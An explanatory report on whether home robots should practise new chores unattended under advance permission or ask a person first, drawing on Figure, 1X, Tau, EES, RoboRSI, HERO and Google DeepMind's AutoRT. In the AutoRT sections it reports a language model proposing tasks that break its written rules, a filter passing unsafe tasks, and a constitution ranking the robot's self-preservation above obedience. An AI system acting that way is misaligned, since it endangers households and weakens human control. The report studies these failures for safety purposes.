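# Unattended robot practice and asking permission before exploratory actions

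## Two ways for a home robot to try something new

A home robot does household chores, such as folding laundry, tidying a floor or loading a dishwasher. Manufacturers teach these robots most of what they can do before delivery, in laboratories, in borrowed houses and from recordings of people at work. The robots still have to learn some things afterwards, because a new home will contain objects and arrangements that were not in the training. A robot can then learn from a person who shows it what to do, or it can try for itself. An *exploratory action* is an attempt whose outcome the robot cannot yet predict well, and which it makes at least partly to learn.

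Exploratory actions sometimes go wrong, so someone has to decide when a home robot may take them. The robot can practise while nobody is present, under written rules and physical limits, or it can ask a person before each new attempt. Unattended practice takes almost none of the household's attention, but nobody sees what happens. Asking keeps a person involved, though the robot learns only as fast as that person is willing to answer.

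### Why training elsewhere is not enough

Training changes the robot's *policy*, the rule or trained model π that takes an observation *o* (camera images, joint positions, perhaps a spoken instruction) and returns an action *a* = π(*o*). *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots made by the California company Figure, splits the work between a slower model that handles goals and a fast policy that issues movement commands 200 times a second. Such a policy relies on its training examples rather than a list of kitchen objects, so it handles a glass well if those examples were similar enough to that glass in that place.

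Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which announced a model for household robots, describes the biggest challenge in robotics as generalization, meaning the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Homes make this hard. Gulf News noted in a report on Figure's work that beds stand at different heights, towels vary in size and material, and clutter hides much of what the robot needs to find. Households also differ in where they keep their glasses and whether a light sleeper has the room above the kitchen. A robot cannot learn these details about one household by training in other people's houses.

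Better training might still shrink the problem a lot, and the best evidence for that comes from Figure. In September 2026 the company published a test of Helix 2.5, a model it had first trained on Index, a large collection of recordings of human behaviour. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company collects these recordings directly from people through a phone app. For the test, Figure took the robot to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data, and had it tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds.

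Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict scoring rules that Figure fixed in advance. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys at no more than a minute each, or fold a towel in three minutes with its four corners within an inch of one another. Figure gave no credit for partial success, and any human intervention for safety made the run a failure. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian daily *Kommersant*, reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A second policy with the same design and task data, but without the training on Index, completed 8.3% by his count and 9% in most other accounts. All of these numbers come from Figure and have not been independently peer reviewed.

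If they hold up, a robot can now arrive in an unfamiliar house having already learned much more of the job than it could have a year or two ago. Figure also says that Helix 2.5, using half as much task data, matched an older policy trained on data from the test site. That is an argument against planning long practice in every home.

It does not remove the need, though. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out that only the homes and the objects were new to the robot. Figure had already taught it the three tasks with data from other places, so the test does not measure how it would cope with a chore nobody had taught it. Even on those three chores, 44% of attempts failed. Mistakes with toys, towels and duvets are also easy to fix. Figure highlighted the robot's ability to correct itself, for example by walking round a bed to straighten a bad fold, but the robot could not undo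 dropping a glass on the floor.

### A dishwasher and an unfamiliar set of glasses

A humanoid robot can already load a dishwasher under good conditions. In January 2026, Figure showed its earlier system, Helix 02, unloading and reloading one in a full-sized kitchen. The task took four minutes and 61 separate actions without human help, according to the company's account in Ngo (2026), *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reported that Figure called the results "early". Infobae reported that Helix 02 depended on data from the same surroundings where it later worked.

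Suppose a robot loads plates and mugs reliably but has never loaded this household's glasses, some of which are plain tumblers and some of which have thin stems. On each attempt it must choose a grip and a force, turn the glass over, lower it between the prongs of the rack, let go, and check that the glass stands. Before it can try again it needs a *reset*, which means returning the scene to a state that allows another attempt. The reset is easy here because the robot only has to lift the glass out and put it back on the counter. Figure reset the scene before every trial in its 30 homes. A robot alone in a kitchen has to do this itself, and if the glass rolls under a cupboard, the robot can't practice with it again that night.

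The robot can't restore a broken glass and try again. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects neither the robot nor the household can undo at reasonable cost, so whether breaking a glass is irreversible depends on the glass. A supermarket tumbler costs a couple of dollars to replace. A grandmother's crystal glass may be irreplaceable but look much the same to a camera, and only the family can tell the robot the difference.

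In the first arrangement, the family gives the robot *advance permission*, an approval for a whole class of attempts, limited by object, room, time or type of action. For example, the robot might be allowed to handle only tumblers from the left-hand cupboard, in the kitchen, between midnight and six, using only the top rack. Caps on speed and grip force add physical limits. If a language model picks what to practise, it can work under a *robot constitution*, a written list of rules that it must follow when it proposes or approves tasks, as in Google DeepMind's AutoRT system. In a step called the *task filter*, a model checks each proposed task against those rules and the robot's abilities, then accepts or rejects it. Once the family is in bed, the robot begins *unattended practice*, which means exploratory actions carried out when no person is present or watching remotely. A family asleep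 upstairs counts as absent here because nobody can see the attempt.

Under the second arrangement, the robot stops at the counter and asks, aloud or by phone, whether it may put this glass in the top rack. The answer is *live permission*, a person's yes or no immediately before a particular attempt. The owner can look at the glass, see that it is the crystal, and refuse. Each question has an *interruption cost*, which is the time and attention it takes from the person who answers and the annoyance it causes them.

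Both arrangements can therefore rest on human consent, but they differ in how early the consent comes and how much it covers. A rule that allows "tumblers" will also allow any glass the robot mistakes for one, whereas a question about the glass on the counter gives the owner a chance to catch the mistake. An owner can also give live permission without observing the action, for example by tapping "yes" from the office.

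### From an empty kitchen to a yes for every attempt

A robot can try something new in four situations, ordered here roughly from least to most human involvement in each attempt. In the first, nobody is watching, and the robot has only its rules, limits and sensors. In the second, one person watches several robots at once, probably on a bank of screens, and steps in when something looks wrong. The *supervision ratio* is the number of robots this person oversees at once; at a ratio of one to ten, each robot gets on average a tenth of the person's attention. In the third, a remote operator attends to a single robot and can take it over by *teleoperation*, which means driving it directly, from nearby or far away. In the fourth, the robot makes no new attempt until a person approves it.

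The order is not a ranking by safety. A remote operator at the controls can stop a bad grip halfway, which the owner in the office cannot do. When the operator controls the robot, though, it is learning from a demonstration and hardly exploring.

We can compare these situations by how many attempts the robot makes, how much harm it does, how many questions it asks, and how long harm goes unnoticed. Improving one of these can worsen another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attempt and its reset take three minutes, and one attempt in a hundred breaks a glass. In six hours overnight, the robot would make 120 attempts, break an expected 120 × 0.01 = 1.2 glasses, and ask no questions. Ending practice at the first breakage would limit the loss to one glass, provided the robot's sensors detect the breakage. The robot would then stop early on about 70% of such nights (1 − 0.99¹²⁰)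 and average about 70 attempts a night.

Now let the robot ask each time, with an owner who will answer three questions an evening. If every answer is yes, the same 120 attempts take 40 evenings. The expected loss is still 1.2 glasses, because a yes does nothing to steady the grip. Live permission lowers the harm per attempt only if the owner's refusals fall on the attempts most likely to fail, or on the glasses that matter most, or if the owner stays to help. (The sum leaves out learning, which should bring the breakage rate down as practice goes on.)

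If a robot practicing alone breaks a glass at one in the morning, the glass may lie in pieces until somebody comes down barefoot at seven. An owner in the room would notice within a second or two, but the robot could also hurt them. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that a humanoid that has fallen over may thrash about and hit anyone close by as it tries to get up. Practicing in an empty kitchen avoids that danger as long as nobody walks in.

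### What home robots do in late 2026

The closest thing to a working service is in San Francisco, where Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean people's homes. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported the launch at the end of July, at $30 an hour for selected applicants. Frandino, in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, described it for Reuters in October as a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier automation struggled.

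So far, Tau's robot relies heavily on people. According to CBS News, technicians in virtual-reality goggles see through the robot's cameras, supervise the software and take over when the robot gets stuck. They can also put it into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said that mostly humans direct where the robot vacuums, and he hopes to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. He also said, "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are." Published accounts disagree about stairs. Koch says the robot cannot climb them, but Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek summary of the Reuters report, lists stairs among the surfaces it can handle. The same summary lists loading and unloading the dishwasher among the jobs that need a remote operator's help.

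1X takes orders for a humanoid robot called NEO at $20,000. When it opened its California factory in April, 1X (2026) said the first robots would go to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and that customer shipments would begin during 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that in October the order page still gave 2026 for the first American deliveries, but cautioned that these were company plans, not proof of widespread use.

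NEO's arrangement for unfamiliar chores falls between advance and live permission, because the owner approves a session and a 1X employee decides each movement within it. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the robot will do basic chores by itself on a schedule the owner sets. For a chore it has not learned, the owner books a session with the employee and gives that person access by voice command or phone. The employee then steers the robot through the job, and the robot learns from the guidance. The owner can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X blocks all cooking at first.

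Other companies are further from putting robots in homes. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI. In *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, the investment research firm Sacra interprets Figure's approach as gathering household data before it has a household product to sell.

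A search found no seller that lets its home robot practise new skills with nobody home. The search covered only 1X specifically, so it is weak evidence about Figure or Sunday, another home-robot company. 1X's robot NEO may well do scheduled chores in an empty house, but it has already learned those chores. For new ones, 1X has so far had a person operate the robot.

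## How a robot practises on its own

The evidence on how robots practise by themselves comes from laboratories, where a robot repeats six steps. It chooses a skill to practise, reaches a state in which that skill can start, tries the skill, judges whether it worked, restores the scene, and updates its policy.

The robot with the unfamiliar glasses reaches a starting state by opening the dishwasher, pulling out the rack and picking up a glass. After each attempt and reset, it uses the result to adjust how it places the next glass.

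In a laboratory, a person can help at any of these steps, and each step can fail once that person leaves. With nobody to say what is worth learning, the robot may spend the night on a skill it cannot improve or the family never needs. If it cannot pull out the rack, it gets no practice with glasses. Nobody is there to press the stop button during a bad attempt. If the cameras miss that a glass is leaning, the robot records a success, and the update trains it to leave glasses leaning. If a reset fails, nobody will put the scene right before morning.

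### Choosing what to practise

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) divides a robot's time after installation into *task time*, when a person has given it a goal, and *free time*, when nobody has given it one and it may choose its own actions. The paper's method, Estimate, Extrapolate and Situate (EES), uses free time to practise the skill whose improvement should most help with the tasks people set later.

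The robot starts with a library of skills such as picking, placing and sweeping. Each skill has a condition for starting, a controller that moves the arm, a condition for stopping and a test of success. The skill also leaves some numbers open, such as where to grip or how fast to sweep. In its free time, the robot learns to choose those numbers for the objects around it, while the rest of the skill stays the same. For example, a robot practising with glasses could learn exactly where over the rack to let go, but it would not invent a new way to hold a glass.

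The *competence* of a skill, *c*, is the probability that it succeeds when the robot starts it with its current way of choosing the numbers. A robot that picks a ball off the floor 80% of the time has a competence of 0.8 at that skill. A planning program strings skills together to complete a task, and the chance that the whole plan works at the first try is the product of the competences:

P(plan succeeds) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

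The product is right only if each skill's chance of success does not depend on how the earlier skills went. Kumar and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since the way a robot grasps an object can affect how well it puts the object down.

Suppose loading a glass takes three skills: picking it up (0.9 chance of success), lowering it into the rack (0.5) and sliding the rack in (0.8). The plan then works 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the time. Raising the 0.5 to 0.6 would increase that to 0.432, while raising the 0.9 to 0.95 would increase it only to 0.38, so the robot should practise lowering the glass.

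Always practising the weakest skill can waste a whole night, although it is the best choice here. One of the test tasks for EES has a slanted table, and a ball placed directly on it rolls off whatever the robot does. A robot that followed the rule would keep placing the ball for ever. The rule could also lead a robot to perfect a skill that none of the family's requests involve.

EES avoids both mistakes in three steps. It first estimates each skill's current competence. The robot has made only a handful of attempts, so the raw success rate is unreliable. EES instead treats each attempt as a Bernoulli trial, a coin flip that succeeds with unknown probability *c*, and represents its uncertainty about *c* as a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose mean is α/(α + β). Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. The starting distribution is Beta(10, 1), with a mean of about 0.91, so EES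 initially treats each skill as likely to work. After three successes and seven failures, the distribution would be Beta(13, 8), with a mean of 0.62. EES sets a new starting distribution after each round of learning because the robot's competence may have changed.

Next, EES extrapolates, predicting how much the skill would improve with more practice. Kumar and colleagues found that a crude rule, which assumes the best recent gain will happen again, did at least as well as an elaborate statistical fit. A skill that has not improved lately gets a predicted gain of zero, so the robot stops practising placing the ball. Finally, EES situates the skill by putting the predicted competence into the plans for recent tasks and calculating how much the average chance of success would rise.

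People's requests during the day therefore determine what the robot practises later. In a simulated playroom, when the goal was to put two toys in a bin, a robot using EES practised sweeping them in about 110 times per run and never practised dropping a toy in by hand. When the goal involved only one toy, it practised dropping about 306 times and never practised sweeping. This is sensible as long as the family's requests stay much the same, which is an assumption built into EES.

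Even after the robot has settled on a skill, it uses the numbers it has learned to prefer in only half of its practice attempts. In the other half, it draws on the broad range it started with. If its preferred placement succeeded 95% of the time and its broader guesses 50%, only about 73% of practice attempts would succeed. A robot that has become good at handling glasses at dinner could therefore break them more often when it practises at night.

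EES also looks only one round of practice ahead. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail when the robot knows how much practice time it has. In the paper's example, a robot can earn a reward of 1 with a single skill or 4 with two other skills used in sequence. All three skills start at a competence of 0.1 and gain 0.1 with each round of practice, and the robot has 20 rounds. One round on the single skill raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2. One round on either of the paired skills raises the pair's expected reward to only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. A robot that looks one round ahead therefore practises the single skill every time and finishes with a reward of 1. It could have brought both paired skills to 1.0 in 18 rounds and earned 4. With only six rounds, though, the single skill would have been better, with an expected reward of 0.7 against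 0.64 for the pair.

The Deliberate Practice method allocates all its practice attempts at once. In a real-robot trial, it had to choose between making toast, which required learning to start the toaster, and making oatmeal, which was worth twice as much but required learning to open and close a microwave. It practised with the toaster when given 30 attempts and with the microwave when given 60. In the harder of two simulated clean-up tasks, EES did worse than choosing skills at random, because it predicted no gain from practising any one skill and had no other way to explore.

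Vats and colleagues prove that their division of the budget is the best possible, but the proof assumes that the predicted rate of improvement is correct. They acknowledge that a robot with overly optimistic starting estimates may practise for a plan it cannot learn in time. Still, the method suits a household that allows practice from midnight to six, since the robot would know its budget. Extending those hours may change which things the robot tries, as well as how often it tries them.

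### Practice on a real robot

Kumar and colleagues tested EES on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. In the Ball-Ring task, Spot has to leave a ball on a slanted table. The solution is to put a ring on the rough left side, where it will not slide, and then set the ball inside the ring. In Cleanup Playroom, Spot has to sweep two toys off a table and into a bin with a brush. Before a single practice sweep, it can have to carry out up to 19 other skills, such as dragging a chair out of the way and fetching the brush.

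The team ran the learning from scratch five times on each task. Each run, or seed, took one to three hours of robot time and included three test tasks at each stage. Mean success on Ball-Ring rose from 0 to 0.2 after 120 skill executions and to 0.8 after 240. On Cleanup Playroom it rose from 0.53 to 0.93 after 120 and stayed there. Each mean comes from only 15 test attempts, so 0.93 is 14 successes out of 15.

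These are large gains for a few hours of practice. However, the team ran only EES on the real robot, so the gains do not show that EES chose skills better than another method would have. In simulation, the team compared EES with seven other methods, and EES needed the fewest attempts.

Spot came close to unattended practice in one important way, because nobody reset the room between attempts. EES has no separate reset step and plans each new attempt from wherever the last one left things. If the toys are already in the bin and the next plan requires them on the table, the robot takes them out.

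But people had done a lot to make the room easier to practise in. They chose low tables so that Spot could see what was on them, and toys heavy enough not to bounce out of the bin every time. They attached a 3D-printed part to the brush to stop it slipping, put wheels on the chair, and fixed small blocks to the slanted table to keep the ring from sliding off the side. They also hand-picked much of the information the learning software used. Without that selection, the playroom robot made no meaningful progress in 2,000 steps in simulation.

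People also stepped in during practice. When Spot lost sight of an object, it searched from different viewpoints. If it still hadn't found the object after more than ten, the staff took control and pointed the robot at it. Kumar and colleagues describe this as rare, but a robot practising alone at night would need the same help if it lost a ball under a sofa.

### Getting stuck and changing skills

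EES depends on two assumptions that matter more in a home than in a laboratory. The first is that the robot can never get permanently stuck, meaning that from any state, some sequence of actions has a chance of returning it to one where it can practise. A robot that drops a ball can pick it up and try again, but it can't do that if it drops and breaks a household's only crystal glass. EES also has no term for the damage a failure does, so it counts a glass left tilted in the rack and a broken glass as one failure each. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a robot could use a simulator to reason about potentially irreversible actions before taking them.

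The other assumption is that the skills are fixed in advance. The team mentions safety as a possible reason, and fixed skills do make advance permission much easier to give. A family that allows "placing tumblers in the top rack" can know roughly which movements that covers, because practice changes only where and how the robot carries them out. For their toaster and microwave, Vats and colleagues similarly limited the settings that determine how hard the robot pushes, and rewarded it for using as little force as the job needed.

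Some newer systems let skills change so that the robot can learn more. *RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with one arm that picks things up from the floor and puts them in bins. Between runs, a group of language-model programs examines what went wrong and rewrites the code of the skill responsible. In run 25, for example, the robot held a wrapper over the correct bin and never let go because an earlier arm movement had reported a small positioning error. The software traced the failure to that movement and revised the placing skill, and the next placement worked.

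Letting the robot change its skills is useful, because it could not have solved that problem by choosing better numbers. But a permission given in the evening may then cover different behaviour by morning. Wen and colleagues test each revision against records of recent runs before the robot uses it, but they do not have the robot physically repeat its earlier tasks. A skill that several chores share could therefore get worse at one of them without anyone noticing until the robot next does that chore. In their trials, staff were present to see this happen.

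### Judging whether an attempt worked

A robot that practises alone has to judge whether its own attempts succeeded. Spot inferred that it had picked something up if its gripper had not closed all the way, and it looked for the object after putting it down. These checks recorded some successes as failures and some failures as successes. The first kind of error mostly wastes an attempt, but the second is worse because the robot learns from a bad example and carries on as though the glass were standing safely, so it might push the rack in and break the glass.

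In simulated manipulation tasks, Wen and colleagues found that about two thirds of the failures of two systems rivalling RoboRSI came from declaring a task finished too early. Typically, the software received a signal that the gripper had released the object and did not check where the object had gone. RoboRSI observes the scene again before it counts a step as complete, and premature finishes made up only 10% to 14% of its failures. Even so, the physical robot once released a bath pouf outside the bucket because its release check did not match what the task required.

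Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such judgments on a real robot arm in *Practice Makes Policies*. In their system, HERO, a model that takes in images and text compares the scene with the goal after each subtask and returns one of three verdicts: the attempt succeeded, it failed, or the robot should call a human. The verdict was correct for 94.5% of attempts, and people in the laboratory corrected the errors. A home robot with the same accuracy, making 120 attempts a night, would misjudge six or seven of them, and nobody would be there to correct those errors.

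HERO starts without human demonstrations and builds its first attempts from four hand-designed movements: grasp, place, push and pull. It stores the attempts it accepts as successful, adapts them to similar scenes, and later trains a policy on the collection. HERO completed 70% of test tasks with the trained policies alone, and 86% when it could also fall back on stored attempts or step-by-step reasoning. The robot evidently learned despite an error rate of one in 18, at least after people had made their corrections.

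Catching a failure before it happens would be better still. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a detector scores each movement the robot is about to make. If the score is low, the robot pauses its usual policy, and a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks a short skill to fix the problem. The model then checks the result. Only the repairs it accepts, from successful attempts, go into the training data, so the policy does not learn to copy the errors that made them necessary.

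In a task that involved opening a drawer, putting a roll of tape inside and closing it again, the starting policy failed all 20 tests. After one round of this training it succeeded in 7 of 20 without help from the detector or the repair skills, and it later reached 12. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy on extra human demonstrations that lasted as long as the robot's own repairs. That policy succeeded in 10 of 20 drawer tests, too small a difference to show which method was better. On a sweeping task, the policy trained on the robot's repairs averaged 84% progress, compared with 63% for the one trained on extra demonstrations. Each method had only one training run per task, but the results suggest that robots can learn at least as much from fixing their own mistakes as from more human demonstrations.

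The detector was the weak point. It was 71% to 83% accurate, depending on the task. The repair skills fixed 70% to 77% of the failures that it correctly flagged. Rui and colleagues calculate that three tries would fix at least 97% of them if the tries were independent. That seems optimistic, because the robot retries the same skill from whatever state the failed repair left, and a second try will not help if the first has knocked the glass over.

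### Restoring the scene

The 2026 systems differ most in who resets the scene between attempts. In skill-space shooting, people do it. The robot made at least 21 attempts per round over four or more rounds, so each task took more than 80 manual resets. Rui and colleagues name automatic resets as a step towards running the system unattended for days or weeks. Vats and colleagues describe their toaster and microwave practice as a series of separate episodes but do not specify who or what restored the kitchen between them, so their trial provides little evidence about practice in an empty house.

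RoboRSI has the most homelike task of the group. Its robot completed 104 runs averaging about 14 minutes each, for a cumulative 24 hours of operation. Before each run, staff restored the room to a common layout and varied the objects and bins. They also supervised the robot for safety and confirmed by eye that objects had landed in the right place. Wen and colleagues plot ten of the runs, chosen after they had looked at the full record. The robot put away nothing in the earliest of these and several objects in most of the later ones, with at least one setback. In a separate demonstration, it put away all nine objects in two scenes without any correction. These results are good evidence that a robot can improve by revising its own skills under supervision, but they provide almost no evidence about what it would do unsupervised.

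HERO comes closest to a robot that cleans up after itself. When it finishes a task, it works out a reverse task and does that too. After stacking blocks, it moves them back to the table, and after taking a croissant out of a drawer, it returns the croissant and shuts the drawer. The researchers collected 664 successful subtask episodes this way, counting both directions. People spent an average of 1.03 seconds per subtask putting the scene right, or roughly 11 minutes in total. The longest run without help was 46 subtasks.

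That is a striking reduction in human work, but the 1.03 seconds count only the time a person spent helping. That person also stayed nearby in case the robot needed them. At the speeds that Li and colleagues report, 46 subtasks take between 30 and 50 minutes, whereas a night of practice lasts six hours. The setting also made practice easier, because the arm stood in one place with its cameras around it and handled things that survive a fall, such as blocks, packages and a roll of bandage.

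Even there, the reverse tasks succeeded only 84.3% of the time. If failures were independent, a robot at that rate would complete about five resets on average before one failed. In the laboratory, HERO could then call a person over to move a block back into place, which took only a moment. At night, with the household asleep, the robot would have to wake someone up, find something else to practise, or stop until morning.

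## Written rules that limit what a robot may try

A robot that practises only the skills in a fixed library is fairly predictable, but one with a language model can also invent its own tasks, so something has to stop it from attempting the bad ones. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) believe AutoRT was the first system to let robots drive around real buildings under a language model's control, set their own goals and act on them. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different tasks.

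The AutoRT team gave the language model a set of written rules, called a robot constitution, to keep the robots' tasks safe. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own output against written principles. People supervised the robots, so AutoRT's results show how well such rules work when a human can still step in.

### A glass on its way through AutoRT

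In one test, the researchers put a robot in front of a toy, a glass, a cable and some electronics, and gave it the prompt "How would you clean this mess?" The language model's proposals included lifting the glass from the table and placing it in the dishwasher. The test ended with the proposals, but the published prompts show how AutoRT would have handled this one.

The robot first drives to a place where its map shows objects. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, describes the scene and names five objects in it. AutoRT uses only this text until the robot moves again. If the text describes an object only as "glass", the later steps have no information to distinguish an ordinary tumbler from family crystal.

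AutoRT then draws one of three policies: teleoperation, a hand-written program that only picks things up, or RT-2, a learned policy that can also move objects together, knock them over, stand them upright, and open and close things. A language model receives the rules, the scene description and an instruction suited to that policy, and proposes a list of tasks. For teleoperation, the researchers asked for ten tasks and told the model to avoid "boring pick and place" because they wanted recordings of varied movements.

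In the task filter, a language model reviews the list. It receives the rules again, a short summary of what each policy can do, and some worked examples, but no description of the scene. For each task, it must either name a policy that could do it or give a reason to reject it. In the worked examples, picking up a tea bag goes to the hand-written program, putting beans into a coffee grinder goes to a human operator, and peeling a banana is rejected because it takes two arms. Loading a glass into a dishwasher would probably go to the operator too. AutoRT then picks a task at random from the accepted ones that suit the policy it drew, and the robot or the operator attempts it.

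Most attempts failed. The hand-written program succeeded in 21% of about 73,000 attempts, RT-2 in 4.7% of 936, and the human operators in 82% of 3,060. The robots did not learn during these attempts, because the aim was to collect varied recordings for later training. The whole fleet averaged about a dozen attempts per task, whereas a robot practising with glasses would repeat one task all night.

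### What the constitution forbids

AutoRT's foundational rules adapt the three laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being. It must protect its own existence, unless that would mean injuring someone. It must obey human orders, unless an order would break either of those rules.

The safety rules keep the robot away from tasks that involve people, animals or other living things, from sharp objects such as knives, and from electrical objects such as computers. The embodiment rules cover what the robot's body cannot do. The robot must not lift anything heavier than a book, and it cannot open a bottle because it has only one arm.

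A final line leaves space for a human command, and a family could write its advance permission there. But the command only partly controls what the robot proposes. When the researchers asked for a theme such as gardening or cleaning, 46 of 75 proposals fitted it, compared with 21 of 75 when they gave no theme. A family that wrote "practise with tumblers" would still need a way to reject proposals that didn't involve tumblers.

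Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction". Ahn and colleagues dropped that clause because their robots had limited agency and they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. They explain this only briefly, but a robot required to prevent every harm might have a reason to abandon almost any task, and an arm that picks up cups can do little in an emergency. Dropping the clause creates a problem in a home. A robot that breaks a glass at one in the morning and leaves the pieces on the floor has not yet injured anyone, and none of the remaining rules requires it to sweep up or wake somebody.

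Asimov ranked obedience above self-preservation. AutoRT reverses that order to protect its robots from people who might ask for tasks that would damage them. An owner may well agree, given what a robot costs. But AutoRT's foundational rules do not mention the household's belongings, so only the safety rules or a specific command would protect a crystal glass.

The safety rules do not clearly protect it either. The team describes them as discouraging the handling of fragile objects, but the printed rules mention only living, sharp and electrical things. Read literally, they allow the glass but forbid the dishwasher and the coffee grinder, which are electrical, even though one of the filter's worked examples accepts the grinder. The language model has to infer that the rule is mainly about computers and similar equipment.

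A model can also break a rule included in its input. For example, the list of cleaning tasks that included the glass also included unplugging a cable from the electronics and coiling it.

### How many bad tasks the filter caught

To test the filter, the researchers took 64 scenes and labelled all 259 tasks that AutoRT proposed for them. They called a task acceptable if it was both safe and feasible, so some of the unsuitable tasks may have been merely impossible. The full count, with the rejections worked out from the published totals, is:

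| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable tasks | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

The filter caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%) and passed the other 14. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Those mistakes do little harm because the robot can try something else. The filter cut the share of unsuitable tasks from 12.0% (31 of 259) to 6.5% (14 of 214).

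All 14 misses came from tasks meant for teleoperation, where the researchers had asked for creative and dexterous movements. The human operators refused to carry them out.

If the 6.5% held in a home, a robot making 120 attempts a night would make about eight that the filter should have stopped, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would hold. With the family asleep, the robot would have no operator and so no teleoperated tasks. That would lower the rate, because AutoRT's filter missed nothing among the tasks for its other two policies. But those policies could do only simple things. A home robot in 2026 can do by itself some of the intricate work that AutoRT left to people, so a language model could propose such tasks at night with nobody there to refuse them.

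Homes also contain knives, medicines and pets, while the AutoRT team had cleared its offices of objects that were unsafe for a robot. A larger share of the tasks proposed in a home might therefore be unsuitable before filtering. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, which should help the filter. The catch rate is also uncertain because the sample had only 31 unsuitable tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 71%.

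Practice also clusters the errors. A robot that filters a task once and then repeats it all night would make no unsuitable attempts on many nights, but on a few nights every attempt would be unsuitable. A household would probably prefer eight scattered mistakes to 120 attempts at the same unsuitable task.

### Scenes designed to test the rules

The researchers also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They removed the constitution from the proposal step, the filter or both. In another version, they encouraged the model to propose harmful tasks, with examples such as pushing a chair while someone is sitting on it. The table shows how many of the tasks that passed each filter were safe.

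| Instructions for the proposing model | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Encouragement to propose harm | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |

With no rules and no filter, 18% of the tasks were safe, and adding a filter without rules did not help. Including the constitution in the proposal step alone raised the safe share to 70%, and including it in both the proposal and filtering steps raised it to 83%. The highest share, 87%, came from the model that the researchers had encouraged to propose harmful tasks. The filter caught 34 of its 36 unsafe proposals, presumably because they were so blatant.

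The filter did less well when the proposing model had already read the constitution. That model made 15 unsafe proposals, and the filter caught 10 of them, or 67%. (The published table prints this fraction as 26/39, which also comes to 67% but does not fit the other numbers. Of the 50 proposals, 35 were safe, which leaves 15, and five of those got through.)

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Applying the rules when tasks are proposed removes many of the obvious violations, so the filter has to judge subtler ones. A filter that uses the same rules may well miss the same violations. In one scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher, the filter rejected cutting paper because scissors are sharp and moving the extinguisher because it was too heavy, but accepted rotating the extinguisher to check its label.

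### Limits that do not depend on a language model

Google DeepMind, in *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), acknowledged that good prompts and self-criticism alone cannot guarantee safety. AutoRT therefore also had physical safeguards. Each robot had to stay inside a fixed driving area, and it paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold. Supervisors had to keep the robots in sight and could stop any of them with a physical emergency switch. Staff also removed hazardous objects before the robots started.

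Driving limits and force stops still work when everyone is asleep, whereas an emergency stop needs someone to press it. But a force stop does little to protect a glass. It can halt an arm that is pushing against a wall or a person, but a thin stem may snap under much less force, and letting go of a glass in the wrong place puts no extra force on the joints.

Removing hazards beforehand suits a home well, because a family that locks the crystal away before bed does not have to rely on the robot to recognise it. Ordinary software can also enforce the time and physical limits in an advance permission without relying on recognition, but a limit such as "only tumblers" still depends on the robot recognising tumblers correctly.

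Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together help prevent accidents. The layers work best when they have different weaknesses. AutoRT's proposal step and filter share a constitution, so their weaknesses probably overlap. A lock on a cupboard has different weaknesses, such as somebody forgetting to use it.

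A robot practising in a kitchen at night also needs to notice when someone walks in. Google DeepMind designed its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models to stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It released a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that this model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. That is the right behaviour for a kitchen at night, but the evidence comes from the company that makes the model.

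### Rules drawn from injury reports

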